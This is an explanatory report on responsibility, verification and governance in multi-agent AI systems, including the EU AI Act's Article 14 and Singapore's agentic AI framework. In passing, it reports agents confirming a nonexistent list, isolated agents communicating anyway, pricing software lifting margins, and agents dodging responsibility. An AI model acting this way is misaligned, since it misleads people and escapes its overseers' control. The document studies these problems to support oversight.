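Engineers can also have agents check their own plans, one of the three research themes in the Southampton agenda. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn describe work by Dennis and colleagues, whose agents compare plans under a stated ethical policy and choose actions that keep people safe. A model checker can verify how the agents choose. HERA, a software library by Lindner and colleagues, lets an agent evaluate an action against several ethical principles.

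These agents reason about harm, which is only part of responsibility. Suppose a drone's battery begins to fail on the way to a clinic. An agent that only avoided harm could land safely and do nothing more. A responsible agent would also have to tell the planner that the clinic still needs its medicine, and remain responsible for the delivery until another agent took it over. Engineers can write this as a formula too:

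AG(assigned → AF(delivered or accepted by another agent))

AF means "at some point, whatever happens". The formula does not set a deadline, so the agency would have to add one.

It is safer to give such an agent duties to fulfil than to have it minimise its own share of responsibility. In the collision discussed earlier, adding a backup planner reduced the first planner's share even though both failed. An agent that minimised its share might therefore involve more agents instead of preventing the crash.

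### Why aligning each agent is not enough

Developers of language models usually work on alignment, making a model follow human intentions and ethical norms. In *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, Hu and colleagues argue that a team of agents also needs agreement, meaning that the agents interpret messages in the same way, act coherently and reach collective decisions that people can trust, with guarantees for the whole system.

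Well-aligned agents can fail to agree, for example when one gives more weight to speed and another to safety. The outcome can also depend on which agent makes the first proposal. Hu and colleagues cite research in which adding more capable agents made a group perform worse.

A common message format does not ensure that agents interpret messages the same way. The Gradient Institute points out that two organisations may both use a field called "deadline" but mean different things by it. If one means the time a drone must leave and the other means the time it must arrive, food may come an hour late without either agent breaking a rule.

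Hu and colleagues assessed whether ten types of application for language-model teams had ways to secure agreement, deal with uncertainty, resist attacks and provide oversight (which they call governance).

| Application | Agreement | Uncertainty | Security | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | Partial | No | No | Partial |
| Industrial automation | Partial | No | No | Partial |
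| Robots and other embodied agents | Partial | No | No | No |
| Scientific discovery | Partial | Partial | No | Partial |
| Debate | Partial | Partial | No | Partial |
| Gaming | Partial | Partial | No | No |
| Simulation of societies | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Financial trading | Partial | No | No | No |
| Recommender systems | Partial | No | No | No |
| Simulation of disease | Partial | No | No | Partial |

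None of the ten had security measures, and only the simulation of societies had full support for anything. In most cases, the "partial" agreement came from written instructions telling the agents how to coordinate. But Hu and colleagues cite only one system for each type, and a research prototype may leave out protections that a commercial product would have, so the table is better evidence of what researchers were neglecting than of how safe current products are.

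Agreement alone is also not enough, since the agents in the AI Village agreed about a list that did not exist. Hu and colleagues recognise that agents may conform to a mistaken majority, and they want people involved throughout a system's life. Regulators would translate ethical principles into technical specifications during design, and experts would build in the checks during development. Evaluators would then test the system in real use, and monitors would watch for new patterns and adapt the system. People and AI moderators would share daily oversight, with people handling ethical dilemmas and exceptional cases.

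### What engineers can verify about language-model agents

Hu and colleagues discuss the objection that formal verification is impractical for language models, which have enormous numbers of parameters, behave partly at random and are hard to interpret. They reply with doubly-efficient debate, in which two models argue about an answer and a judge checks only a small, fixed number of the crucial steps. An honest model can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

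The method is promising for questions that break down into steps a judge can check. It would not help two models decide whether a field is still dry if the only photograph is a day old. It also checks a particular answer, but a team may go wrong over a long series of exchanges.

Engineers can already verify much of the software around a language model. In Abeywickrama and Ramchurn's model, an agent may have several permitted actions in the same state, and the checker considers all of them. Engineers could model a language-model agent the same way, as free to choose any action its tools allow. Suppose every drop command passes through an ordinary program that blocks it unless the photograph is newer than the last flood warning. If the checker finds no way to bypass that program, the rule holds whatever text the language model produces.

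This proof depends on a complete list of the agent's possible actions and on correct times for the photographs. The OpenAI agents that communicated when they were supposed to be isolated show that a list can be incomplete. The approach also works better for some properties than for others:

| Question | What engineers can establish |
|---|---|
| Can the agent order a drop without a recent photograph? | They can prove that it can't, if every drop command passes through the check |
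| Will it eventually deliver the food? | They can't prove this if it is free to do nothing, but they can pass the task to a person after a time limit |
| Is its description of the field true? | They can only compare the description with other evidence |
| Does it understand "deadline" as the other agents do? | They can define the word and test many examples, but not every possible message |

For questions without proofs, engineers might want the agent to estimate its own uncertainty. Hu and colleagues discuss the objection that a model's internal probabilities can miss the context and meaning of what it writes. They cite work by Kuhn and colleagues that measures uncertainty about meanings instead of exact words, so "the field is dry" and "there is no water on the field" count as the same answer. A model can still give the same wrong answer every time, so Hu and colleagues also mention a proposal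 to judge AI systems by whether they avoid negligent falsehoods. By that standard, an agent that called a flooded field dry would have failed if it could have checked the photograph's age, however confident it was.

Asking a second model helps less than one might expect. The Gradient Institute cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

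### Where one organisation's design stops

Engineers can enforce requirements only on systems that their organisation controls. The Gradient Institute divides deployments into three tiers, based on the rules that all the interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who can act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | That organisation can change or stop any agent | One relief agency's fleet |
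| A federation has common rules | Each organisation governs its own agents, while the federation or a platform sets the terms and runs shared systems | Two agencies agree on rules for the mountain pass |
| Agents meet in an open environment with no central authority | Each organisation can restrict its own agents, but other protection depends on voluntary standards, public infrastructure or government action | The agencies' drones meet drones from unknown owners |

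When one organisation governs all the agents in a system, its engineers can test them together and build controls that apply to all of them. For example, a command that stops an orchestrator should also stop the agents it started, or they may keep running unsupervised.

In a federation, some faults need action on both sides. The Gradient Institute describes a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 and later corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checks its limit only at the start of the negotiation, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company could have made the agent check again before committing. Once the deal is done, the company can't cancel it alone, and only the marketplace could have given every buyer a cooling-off period.

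Organisations may also profit from the harm. The institute cites a study that found German petrol stations' margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing software. The programs could not communicate directly. A station owner has little reason to correct this, so a marketplace or regulator has to watch prices across all the sellers.

In open environments, an organisation may not know whom it is dealing with. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. One person can use many agents to create the appearance of wide agreement or a good reputation. The institute therefore advises organisations to treat unknown agents as untrustworthy and to limit what their own agents can do. A widely trusted system for identifying agents would help, but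 nobody has built one yet.

An organisation can also be in a different tier from the one it planned for. A company may build a help desk for human customers and believe it controls every agent involved. When customers start sending their own agents, the company's tests no longer cover the resulting interactions.

The framework organises expert judgement about risks and controls but does not measure how well the controls work. It focuses on exchanges between software agents and defers research on workplaces where people and agents delegate tasks to each other. Designers of human-agent collectives therefore have to add what it omits, such as how many drones an operator can watch.

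### Legal duties of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, guard against trusting it too much, and interpret its output. They must also be able to override it, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

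The duty does not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review explains. These include systems for employment, education and critical infrastructure. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems. It therefore includes Article 14, which is in section 2. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the obligations will apply from 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Act will take full effect in 2028.

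The Act will not apply directly to some robots, because the amendment exempts products covered by the EU's Machinery Regulation, as SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains. The European Commission can still add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI under that regulation. Different laws may also govern different parts of a single multi-agent system. The relief agency's planner might fall under the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes software that sets priorities for dispatching emergency services, while aviation law mainly governs the agency's drones.

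Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Under the framework, organisations should assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help end users act responsibly. It deals with agents more directly than Article 14 does, for example by recommending that organisations decide which steps need human approval.

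| | Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding for the high-risk systems it covers, once it applies | Voluntary |
| Main approach | The provider builds in the means of oversight | The organisation limits its agents and makes people accountable for them |
| Left to designers | How fast a stop must work, what a safe state is, and how many agents one person can oversee | Which actions need approval in a particular system, and how to keep reviewers from approving them by reflex |

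Dignum (2025), in *Responsible AI and Autonomous Agents*, argues that responsible governance can drive innovation instead of blocking it. This is most plausible when a law sets requirements that designers can test. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does this only in part, because engineers can test a stop button but have no single measure of "effective" oversight.

Neither instrument gives anyone authority over another organisation's agents, so two agencies could comply with both instruments and their drones could still block each other in the mountain pass.
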